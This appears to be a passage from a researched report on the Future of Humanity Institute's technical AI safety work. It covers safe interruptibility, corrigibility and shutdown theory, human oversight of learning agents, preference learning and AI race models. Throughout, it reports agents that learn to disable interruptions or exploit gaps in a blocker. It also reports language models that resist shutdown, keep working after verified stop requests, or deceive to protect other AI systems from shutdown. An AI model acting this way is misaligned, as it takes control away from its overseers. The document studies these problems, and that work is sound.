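The guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite training. In the example where operators press the button every time the agent visits a state, the agent tries the action that neither policy favours only about seven times over a million visits. This is enough for the proof, but a real robot would learn very slowly from so few tries.

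The schedule in that example also makes the button useless on the first visit, when θ is 1 − 1/√1, or zero. Designers can improve on this by setting θ to 1 − 0.1/√n, for which the theorem still holds. The button then works 90 per cent of the time from the start, but the agent will try the neglected action less than once, on average, in a million visits. These slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether a faster schedule could keep the guarantee, but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* suggests that faster ones may be enough in practice.

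The requirement that a Q-learning agent can always return to an earlier state is easy to meet in a simulator, where the program can reset everything at the start of each run, but a real warehouse can't be reset that way.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct. Suppose the designers forgot to penalise a robot for knocking over shelves, and an operator stops it whenever it is about to hit one. A safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being stopped, so it will head for the shelves again as soon as people leave it alone. The interruptions only give the operator time to correct the reward.

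An agent could instead treat a press of the button as evidence about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites a 2017 result by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who showed that an agent will accept shutdown if it is trying to serve a person's interests and is unsure what they are. Orseau and Armstrong's method discards this evidence, but it also doesn't depend on the agent interpreting it correctly.

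Finally, a Q-learning agent has only a table of estimates, so it cannot reason about its operators or deceive them. A more capable system might infer from general knowledge that people are likely to switch it off, even if nobody had ever done so, and the theorem about Q-learning does not cover that case.

### One piece of corrigibility

MIRI called the paper "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility". Corrigibility is the wider property that an AI system accepts correction, modification and shutdown by its operators. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent that would also not deceive its programmers and would repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it.

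To make the problem manageable, they studied an agent with a shutdown button. Its utility function should give it reason to:

- shut down when people press the button;
- do nothing to prevent them from pressing it;
- do nothing to cause them to press it;
- build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not work. If it expects a reward of 10 for continuing and 5 for shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. If shutting down brings 20, it has a reason to get them to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Armstrong's compensation makes the two amounts equal, but Soares and colleagues found that the version they studied failed in other ways.

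An agent compensated in this way will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure that other machines obey the button. If it writes software for heavy construction machinery, for instance, it has no reason to spend a minute making the machinery stop on command.

The agent may also press its own button to escape bad luck. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10. Compensation gives it the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so it expects 10 from building the arm, twice what it expects from watching.

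Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still "wide-open", and Orseau and Armstrong solved a smaller one. According to MIRI, the difference is that compensation deals with changes to an agent's goals, while interruptibility deals with changes to its policy. In the limit, a Q-learning agent has no reason to prevent or cause interruptions, but the definition of interruptibility doesn't require it to be honest, repair its button or build obedient successors. Nayebi (2025) makes much the same criticism of both methods in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

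Yudkowsky (2017), who co-wrote the corrigibility paper, called Orseau and Armstrong's work "groundbreaking" in his wiki entry *Interruptibility*. The word fits their definition of interruptibility better than their theorem about Q-learning, which follows quickly from older results on when Q-learning finds the best policy.

### Several agents at once

El Mahdi El Mhamdi and three colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, extended the idea to groups of agents in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility*, presented at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in 2017. In their example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. His controls still work when Bob's car is very close, but he is afraid to brake then, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely.

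Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not work for groups of agents, because it compares an agent with the best possible policy, and in a group the best policy depends on what the others do. The EPFL researchers replaced it with two conditions. Interruptions must not stop the agents from repeatedly trying every action in every state, and they must not affect how an agent revises its estimates after a given step.

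Agents that can observe what all the others did meet both conditions if they use a method such as Q-learning, but agents that observe only their own actions do not. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only when their choices match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. The first agent learns that 0 rarely earns a reward, but it cannot detect that this is because its partner keeps being interrupted.

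The remedy is to tell every agent when an interruption has taken effect on any of them, and to delete those steps from the training data. Deletion is safe here because, given the agents' state and actions, an interruption is no more likely before a bad result than before a good one. It was a mistake for the robot at the cliff because it removed the walks that were about to go badly. The proofs cover only agents that store what they learn in tables. El Mhamdi and his colleagues left neural networks to future work, and warned that a network might overfit to the situations that interruptions push it into.

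### DeepMind's gridworlds

DeepMind tried the idea on neural networks in the same year. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced a set of small test environments on chessboard-like grids. Jan Leike had come to DeepMind from FHI, and Orseau was also a co-author.

In the off-switch test, an agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. One cell on the way has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it for the rest of the run. The agent earns the most reward by making a short detour to a button that disables the interruption. A safely interruptible agent would ignore the button and walk straight on. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning, and they also ran a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update on some of the other tests.

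| Algorithm | Kind | Off-switch test | Whisky test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | On-policy | Learned to disable the interruption | Not suitable |
| Rainbow | Off-policy | Ignored the interruption | Drank the whisky |
| Rainbow with Sarsa's update | On-policy | Not reported | Avoided the whisky |

The off-switch results agree with the theory, although the theorems do not cover neural networks. The results also depended on details of the code. An interruption replaced the agent's move left with a move up, which kept it in the same cell. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow so that it recorded the move up rather than the move left. Otherwise it would have learned that moving left often fails in that cell, and would again have treated the interruption as part of the environment. They also switched off one of Rainbow's usual features, which would have made the algorithm partly on-policy.

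The whisky test shows a disadvantage of off-policy learning. An agent on its way to some gold can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, after which it moves at random most of the time. Rainbow's estimate of the drink's value assumed that it would follow the best policy afterwards, although the random moves would prevent that. Rainbow had been safe to interrupt because it ignored departures from its own policy in the same way.

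### Newer theories of shutdown

Theorists have since returned to the harder problem of a capable agent that knows about its shutdown button. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the proof. One condition is that the agent does not mind tampering with the button in itself, and some natural responses to the theorem reject that condition.

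Thornley proposes having agents compare only futures of the same length, so that they will not give anything up to make their lives longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this can hurt performance, and that such an agent would treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down. It might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, as Soares and colleagues had feared, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this.

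Aran Nayebi proved that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 demands in every environment where an agent can tamper with its reward and some disasters score well. He proposes five separate objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The weights are so far apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience. If training gets each objective nearly right, the chance of a violation stays small. The difficulty is then teaching a machine what counts as telling the truth or having an irreversible effect.

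Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as the literature suggests, at least where an existential catastrophe is at stake, because an agent might have many goals, including human welfare, and a catastrophe would defeat most of them. He also thinks that several proposed solutions reduce performance too much. He counts Orseau and Armstrong's paper among the formal work that supports optimism, but it does so only for agents built to ignore future interruptions.

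### Language models

The 2016 theorems do not apply to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents. A model's state is all the text in its context, and the same long text rarely recurs, so the model cannot try every action in every state repeatedly, as the theorems require. After training these models to predict text, companies commonly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards whatever earned more reward. Leike and colleagues classed policy gradient, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong had thought it unclear whether such methods would be easy to fix.

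Interruptions also reach a language model differently. In the 2016 scheme, an interruption overrides the agent's actions, whereas a language model may receive a shutdown request as text and choose how to respond. Operators can still cut the power or stop the program, but a capable agent may have chances to interfere first. The model usually does not learn while it works, so its response depends on its earlier training and its instructions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) makes a similar distinction, noting that how to treat interventions matters during training but not once the policy is finished.

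One lesson carries over to training. If developers stop a model partway through a task and score the unfinished work as a failure, a policy-gradient method will tend to favour behaviour that avoids interruption.

Tests of how language models respond to shutdown have had mixed results. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when explicitly told not to. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* re-examined this kind of test and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. The model had apparently been trying to finish what it saw as its main task. Thorstad adds that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models, and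 that nothing serious was at stake in the task.

These objections weaken the case for an instinct of self-preservation, but a machine can still resist shutdown because it misunderstood its priorities. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models used deception to protect other AI systems from shutdown. The 2016 definition does not cover this because it concerns only interruptions of the agent itself.

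In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) put shutdown requests into records of software work and tested whether seven recent models would stop. The models could verify a request by checking its digital signature. They nearly always stopped, with average failure rates below 4 per cent in each of three settings, but the rates varied a good deal between models. Some models carried on even after confirming the signature, citing unfinished work as a reason. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether a model would try to prevent people from making the request.

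Without the signature check, failures were generally more common. The models that most readily obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with forged ones. Orseau and Armstrong had allowed for forged requests in 2016. They wanted an agent to be interruptible only in ways its designers specified, such as by a digitally signed message.

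## What other technical safety research did FHI produce?

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that an agent's designers had given it the right reward. Much of FHI's other technical work dealt with cases where designers cannot do that, or where an agent might do serious damage before it learned to behave safely. Owain Evans ran most of the experimental projects, with a few collaborators and interns. Jan Leike worked on the theory of learning agents, while Stuart Armstrong and Eric Drexler looked for kinds of AI that might be inherently less dangerous.

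### Learning what people want

People find it hard to write down everything they care about, so researchers would like machines to work it out from what people do. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, runs reinforcement learning backwards. It starts from a person's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. To do this it needs some assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is that they pick the best option apart from random slips. The probability of choosing action *a* is then proportional to

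e^(α × the expected utility of *a*)

where α measures how reliable the person is. At zero they choose at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman objected that people's mistakes are not random. In their main example, Alice walks across a small grid of streets to find lunch. Suppose a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 18 to her and donuts are worth 10. Under hyperbolic discounting, a common model of temptation, she divides each meal's value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. At the start, the café is ten steps away and the nearest donut shop seven, so the café is worth 18/11, or about 1.6, and the donuts 10/8, or 1.25. She sets off for the café, but her route passes a second branch of the donut shop. One step from its door, the donuts are worth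 10/2, or 5, while the café, now three steps away, is worth only 18/4, or 4.5, so she goes in for donuts.

The standard method handles this walk poorly, because someone who wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. If Alice gives in often enough, the method will infer that she prefers donuts, and a digital assistant that relied on it would direct her to the nearest branch.

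Evans and his co-authors wrote an algorithm that considers many possible Alices, with different tastes, beliefs and degrees of impatience. Some of them foresee their own weakness and take a longer route to avoid the donut shop. The algorithm calculates how probable each Alice is, given the observed walks. In one test, a simulated walker ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, whereas a version of the algorithm that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred donuts.

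Because Alice was fictional, Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with people's judgements of the same walks. After seeing evidence that the walker liked the café, 120 people rated possible explanations and gave the highest ratings to those involving temptation. Of the 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to the algorithm's 59 per cent, but also to an even split. Agreement with onlookers shows only that the algorithm's inferences resemble people's guesses. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this by listing a better standard of comparison among their priorities for further work.

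A harder problem is that the same behaviour can have several explanations. A walker who takes the long way to the café may be avoiding donuts, or may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved more generally that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from how they fail to get it, even if the simplest explanation is preferred. Any algorithm that infers preferences from behaviour therefore has to start with assumptions about human irrationality, and the accuracy of its conclusions depends on them.

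Evans's team also turned the approach into an interactive online textbook at agentmodels.org, which they completed in early 2017. It teaches readers to write a short program that models a decision-maker, including its biases, and then to infer the decision-maker's goals from its choices.

The original difficulty remains largely unsolved. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) still describe the assumption that people act almost optimally as a big limitation of inverse reinforcement learning. They relax it by studying a person who starts out badly and improves with practice, and prove that an observer can recover the person's goals in some of these cases but not in others.

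### Supervising an agent while it learns

A reinforcement learning agent learns that an action is bad by trying it. That is acceptable when a robot might drop a box, but not when a car might hit a pedestrian. Evans and his collaborators wanted to know whether a human supervisor could prevent every serious accident while an agent learned by trial and error.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that sits between an agent and its environment and lets a person change the agent's actions, rewards or observations. The person does not need to know how the agent works, so the same program can supervise any learning algorithm. In one example, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava pits. If it tries to step into the lava, the person keeps it where it is and gives it a penalty of at least 200 points. The agent becomes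 less likely to try that step again, although it never touched the lava.

The supervisor may have only a rough idea of which actions are bad. Suppose a person can estimate the long-run value of every action to within 1 point, and the program blocks any action that looks more than 2 points worse than the best-looking one. The program will never block the best action, because the errors in the person's estimates of any two actions add up to at most 2 points. It can allow an action up to 4 points worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state this bound for all of the agent's future reward, but their proof covers only one action at a time. An agent that lost 4 points at every step, with each step's reward counting 90 per cent as much as the one before, would lose 40 points in total.

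The experiments were small and had no human supervisor. In a simplified version of Pong, a program stopped the agent from moving its paddle faster than a set limit. An agent trained without the program eventually learned to respect the limit almost as well, but it scored about five times worse over all of training.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human oversight of AI agents. William Saunders and Girish Sastry, who were interns at FHI, watched agents play three Atari games for about four and a half hours each, with the games slowed down, and blocked every move that would have led to a catastrophe. They then trained a neural network, the "blocker", to imitate their decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

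| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | About 1 per 10,000 frames, against 50 without supervision |

Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Saunders and his co-authors also tried punishing an agent heavily for catastrophes without blocking them, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it was no longer punished for going there, and further training gradually overwrote the lesson. Its probability of making a catastrophic move swung between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers froze its learning and had it always take its preferred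 action, it stopped attempting catastrophes. An agent that is still learning therefore always needs supervision, either from the original supervisor or from a replacement.

Road Runner was harder because losing a life at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where points were easier to get than on the second. An early blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen and wait in the right-hand corner for the Coyote to kill it, which the blocker did not recognise as dangerous. The agent found this gap by trying things at random, without being designed to deceive its supervisor, and training then rewarded it for using the gap. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training data, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

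They were candid about the cost of supervision. The time a person must spend is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe attempt × attempts needed to train the blocker

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The time was short because a beginner makes many mistakes. An agent that already avoided the forbidden zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Examples of an agent's mistakes therefore take longer to gather when the agent is already safer. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms that an agent is slow to reach, supervision would take at least a year.

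The test was also easy in one respect, because a supervisor could avert every catastrophe at the last moment. That isn't always possible in driving, where a person may see a pedestrian too late to brake.

Later researchers sometimes overstated the paper's success. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) credits it with a method that could train agents "without a single catastrophe", but this was true in only two of the three games. Roboticists still use the general idea, and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites both FHI papers. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning system decides when to take over from a robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control, much as the blocker did. This reduces the human labour, but a person still stays on hand in case the system fails.

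Saunders and his colleagues punished an agent for being stopped so that it would learn from the interruption, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's work on safe interruptibility aimed for an agent that would learn nothing from being stopped. Both approaches can be right, since some interruptions correct the agent's conduct and others have nothing to do with it, but an engineer has to tell the agent which is which.

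### The theory of ideal learners

Leike, by contrast, studied ideal learning agents with unlimited computing power, in worlds far more complicated than an Atari game. Bostrom's argument was about machines much more capable than any that existed, and theory was one of the few ways to study such machines in advance.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, always takes the action that looks best on average given its current beliefs. By 2015 Leike and Hutter had shown that this can go badly wrong. If the agent starts with a strong belief that departing from its routine will bring disaster, it never departs from it, and so never learns that the belief is false.

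Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, showed that an old and simple method avoids this. The agent draws a possible world at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it lived there. Then it revises its beliefs and draws again. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains why this works. If the agent draws a world that is too optimistic, it gets less reward than expected and learns that it was wrong. If a world is too pessimistic, the agent will do better than that world predicts when it acts on a more accurate one. The best plan in any world that remains is also a good plan in reality.

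Under the theorem, the expected gap between the agent's future rewards and the best possible ones shrinks to zero. If the world also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, its average loss per step shrinks to zero too. Neither result limits how long this takes. An example that Leike worked out with Armstrong shows that the agent never stops making occasional mistakes. In it, a shortcut may open at some unknown time, so the agent has to keep checking it forever and loses reward on every visit when it is still closed.

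Thompson sampling can also be wasteful. Suppose one lever always pays 0.99, one of a hundred others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A sensible person would settle for the first lever, but a Thompson sampler would try about fifty of the others to find the one that pays 0.01 more.

The theorem identifies a safety problem more than it solves one. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent stuck in a trap counts as acting optimally, because all its remaining options are equally bad. An agent that is certain to learn the best policy has to try every trap, in case there is "hidden treasure" inside. Saunders and Sastry had to block their agents because agents that learn by trial and error make mistakes, and the theory shows that greater intelligence does not remove this problem.

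Another of Leike's 2016 papers dealt with agents that share a world with equally clever agents. To predict an opponent, an agent has to give some probability to the strategy the opponent is actually using, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game who know the rules and meet this condition eventually play almost the best possible responses to one another. It is hard to find a set of strategies for which the condition holds. An agent that considers every strategy in a set and works out the best reply usually ends up with a strategy outside the set, so an opponent who reasons the same way will not have considered it.

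*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Suppose every strategy on the list cooperates until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best reply is always another strategy of the same kind, so players who consider only these strategies have a grain of truth. If the list also includes "copy whatever the other player did last", the best reply may not be on it.

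Their solution uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the two are equally likely. If it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs each number half the time, and neither answer is false. With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues built a set that contains every strategy a computer could follow and the best replies to them. They also proved that Thompson samplers come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy, even when the game is unknown to them. Ordinary computers can approximate the construction, but nobody can tell when an approximation has become accurate.

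This mattered to safety researchers because standard theories such as AIXI place the agent outside the world it studies. A real AI system would be part of that world, along with other AI systems and people trying to predict it.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the result resolved a longstanding open problem, and FHI's annual review repeated the claim. The claim was partly premature. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain that the earlier paper concentrated on unknown games and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2025 paper, which Leike and Jessica Taylor co-wrote, supplies one.

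Research on this subject continues. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related oracle to describe agents that are part of the universe they predict. But this research is mathematics about idealised agents, and it has had no obvious effect on how companies build or control AI systems. FHI also deserves only modest credit, since Leike listed the Australian National University as his affiliation on both papers and included the proofs about several agents in his thesis there.

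### Did Leike's work at FHI lead to learning from human feedback?

Leike became known for a method quite different from this theory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips.

| Author | Employer given in the paper | Connection with FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Research associate while a student at Berkeley |
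| Jan Leike | DeepMind | Research fellow in 2016, then research associate |
| Tom Brown | None given | None known |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | None known |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | None known |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | None known |

Leike was still an FHI associate when "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" appeared in June 2017, as FHI reported that summer. But the paper thanks OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting the research and does not mention FHI. It traces its basic approach to papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and its way of asking for comparisons to a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. It cites neither Leike's paper on Thompson sampling nor the one on the grain of truth.

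"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" has two smaller connections to FHI. Evans read a draft, and the paper cites a workshop paper by David Krueger, Leike, Evans and John Salvatier, about agents that are penalized for observing their reward, as a guide to choosing which comparisons to ask for, though it leaves that idea for future work. Leike's time at FHI therefore preceded the method but did not lead directly to it. FHI has a better claim to having been part of a small community whose members read one another's drafts.

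The method is still a useful comparison for Evans's research, because it addressed the same two problems and was adopted much more widely. It needed little human supervision, since a person compared clips one or two seconds long and saw less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. An Atari game took about five hours of labour, which cost around $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Saunders and Sastry had spent a similar number of hours on each game, but they had to watch every frame because they wanted to prevent accidents. Comparing clips would not have prevented them, because the person sees an accident only after it has happened.

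Christiano and colleagues also made the assumption Evans had criticised. In their model, the chance that a person prefers one clip rises with its reward according to the same exponential formula, and 10 per cent of the time the person answers at random. The model doesn't allow for someone who reliably prefers the wrong thing, as Alice does at the donut shop. The method worked anyway, perhaps because judging a backflip involves little temptation. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice may well prefer flattery, and then the difference between what people choose and what they would want on reflection matters again.

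### AI that does less

Armstrong's work on low-impact AI started from the idea that if nobody managed to specify human values correctly, designers might at least build a system that changes little in the world beyond its task. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), which Armstrong wrote with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, looks for a general definition of impact that would restrain a powerful AI even if its goal were simple or dangerous. The basic idea is to compare how the world is likely to be if people switch the AI on with how it would be if they did not, and to reduce the AI's reward by a penalty based on the difference.

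This would help with the paperclip-making agent that keeps acquiring resources to check its count, because building a thousand sensors would incur a large penalty. But every action changes something, even if only by moving air molecules, so the designers have to decide which changes count. They also have to set the penalty high enough to affect the agent's behavior but low enough that the agent still acts. Some tasks, such as curing a disease, are valuable precisely because they have a large impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the existing proposals and concluded that a formal definition of low impact was still elusive, especially one that engineers could build into a real system.

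An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can still affect the world through its answers, though it seems to avoid most of these difficulties. For example, if investors asked an oracle for next month's share prices and rewarded it for accuracy, it could predict a crash, which would lead them to sell and make the prediction come true. In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual" oracle to prevent this. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone until the outcome is known, and the oracle is rewarded for accuracy only on those occasions. It therefore does best to give the answer that would be accurate if nobody read it, and has nothing to gain from influencing its readers. The method is closely related to Armstrong's utility indifference.

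The design works only for questions whose answers people can check later, and it doesn't help someone who wants to know what will happen once they act on the advice. Early chatbots looked a little like oracles, since they only answered questions. But companies trained them to please their users and soon gave them tools to act with, because there was demand for assistants that did things.

Drexler, who was known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that advanced AI had to be a single agent. Vincent Müller had raised the same doubt in 2014, and Drexler tried to describe the alternative. By 2016 he was presenting a model of recursive improvement through automated research and development. In Good's intelligence explosion, a machine designs a better version of itself, whereas in Drexler's model people use many specialised systems to automate the steps of AI research. One system might suggest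 designs, another train them and a third test the results. Progress could become very fast without any single system improving itself or having its own plans.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler was drafting documents on this for limited circulation in early 2017. FHI published the full argument, *Reframing Superintelligence*, only in 2019. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. Developing new services is itself one of the services. A system that translates a document and then stops has little use for self-preservation or extra computers, so Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis gives much less reason to fear it.

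Drexler offered no experiments or theorems, and his argument showed that people could build powerful AI this way, not that they would. An agent that pursues a goal for days without asking for help is worth a lot of money, and a company that avoids building one may lose to a competitor that doesn't. People can also misuse services or combine them into something that behaves like an agent.

By 2026 he looked partly right. AI companies use their own models throughout their research, and people still direct the projects, which is closer to his picture than to a lone machine that rewrites its own code. But he expected a wide range of specialised systems, and the companies instead built a few general-purpose language models that can translate, write programs and plan, then turned them into agents.

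## What did FHI's papers on AI races, openness and policy argue?

An AI developer that spends time on precautions may lose to a competitor that skips them, in which case its safety research does little good. FHI's researchers studied this problem in a 2013 mathematical model of a race, an essay on how much developers should share, a list of criteria for AI policy and a history of the atomic bomb. FHI credited the last three papers to SAIRC, its joint centre with Cambridge.

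### A race between AI teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. FHI issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The first AI is so powerful in this model that only the winner's precautions matter. Three quantities describe each team:

- Capability, *c*, is how good the team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and µ.
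- Safety, *s*, is the level of precautions the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, *e*, is how much the team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

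The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, a weak team that does this will still usually lose to a strong one, but if µ is 0.1, the team that takes fewer precautions will almost always win.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. They did this for when nobody knows any team's capability, when each team knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's. A team might not know its own capability because, in 2013, AI researchers knew their budgets and staff but not how hard the problem was, so they could not tell how close they were to solving it.

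Suppose there are two teams, e is 1 and µ is 1.5, and the teams' capabilities turn out to be 1.2 and 0.9.

If nobody knows these numbers, both teams choose a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams. Here that is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A team that lowered its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5. Winning is worth 0.75 more to it than losing, so its average gain would be 0.005. But it would already win half the time, and in those cases the extra danger would reduce its payoff by 0.01, for an average loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team benefits from changing its safety level. The stronger team wins, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

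If each team knows its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), which here is c/2. The stronger team's safety is then 0.6 and the weaker team's 0.45, so the stronger team wins with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. A weak team has less to lose by cutting precautions, because it seldom wins and so seldom suffers the consequences, and the stronger team has to allow for this.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap between the teams divided by e, or 0.3. Any higher level would give the weaker team a reason to overtake. For example, if the leader chose 0.5, its rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The rival would take that small chance of success because losing is worth nothing to it when e is 1. If the leader chooses 0.3, the rival could win only by giving up all precautions and causing a certain disaster, so it has no reason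 to try. The chance of disaster is now 70 per cent.

If enmity were lower, at e = 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6, because its rival would do as well by losing to a fairly safe AI as by overtaking with a dangerous one.

The averages over all possible capabilities, with µ still at 1.5, follow from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
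|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in every column. When nobody knows any team's capability, each of five teams wins only a fifth of the time, so a team that cuts its precautions seldom suffers the consequences, yet the cut improves its chances of winning as much as it would with fewer teams. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the average gap between the best two teams shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, so the leader can take fewer precautions without falling behind.

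However, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With µ at 10 and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

In this model, information never makes the race safer, because it lets teams learn that they are weak or that a rival is close. The table shows that whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on the model's other parameters.

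Armstrong and colleagues suggested favouring kinds of research in which teams gain little by cutting corners. They also recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They noted that secrecy about capabilities might reduce the danger in some cases but would make trust harder to build.

### Would rational teams race?

Toby Ord thought that rational teams would have strong reasons to avoid such a race. He presented an early version of his argument in 2016, according to Kumar, but never published it. In *AI races*, he argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety because all of them can do better. For instance, they could draw lots to decide who drops out or agree to publish their safety research.

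The race model shows why such a bargain is attractive. Suppose two equally capable teams know each other's capabilities, and e is 1. Because neither has a lead, both abandon all precautions and disaster is certain. If they instead tossed a coin and the loser withdrew, the winner could build its AI in complete safety, and each team would have an even chance of success.

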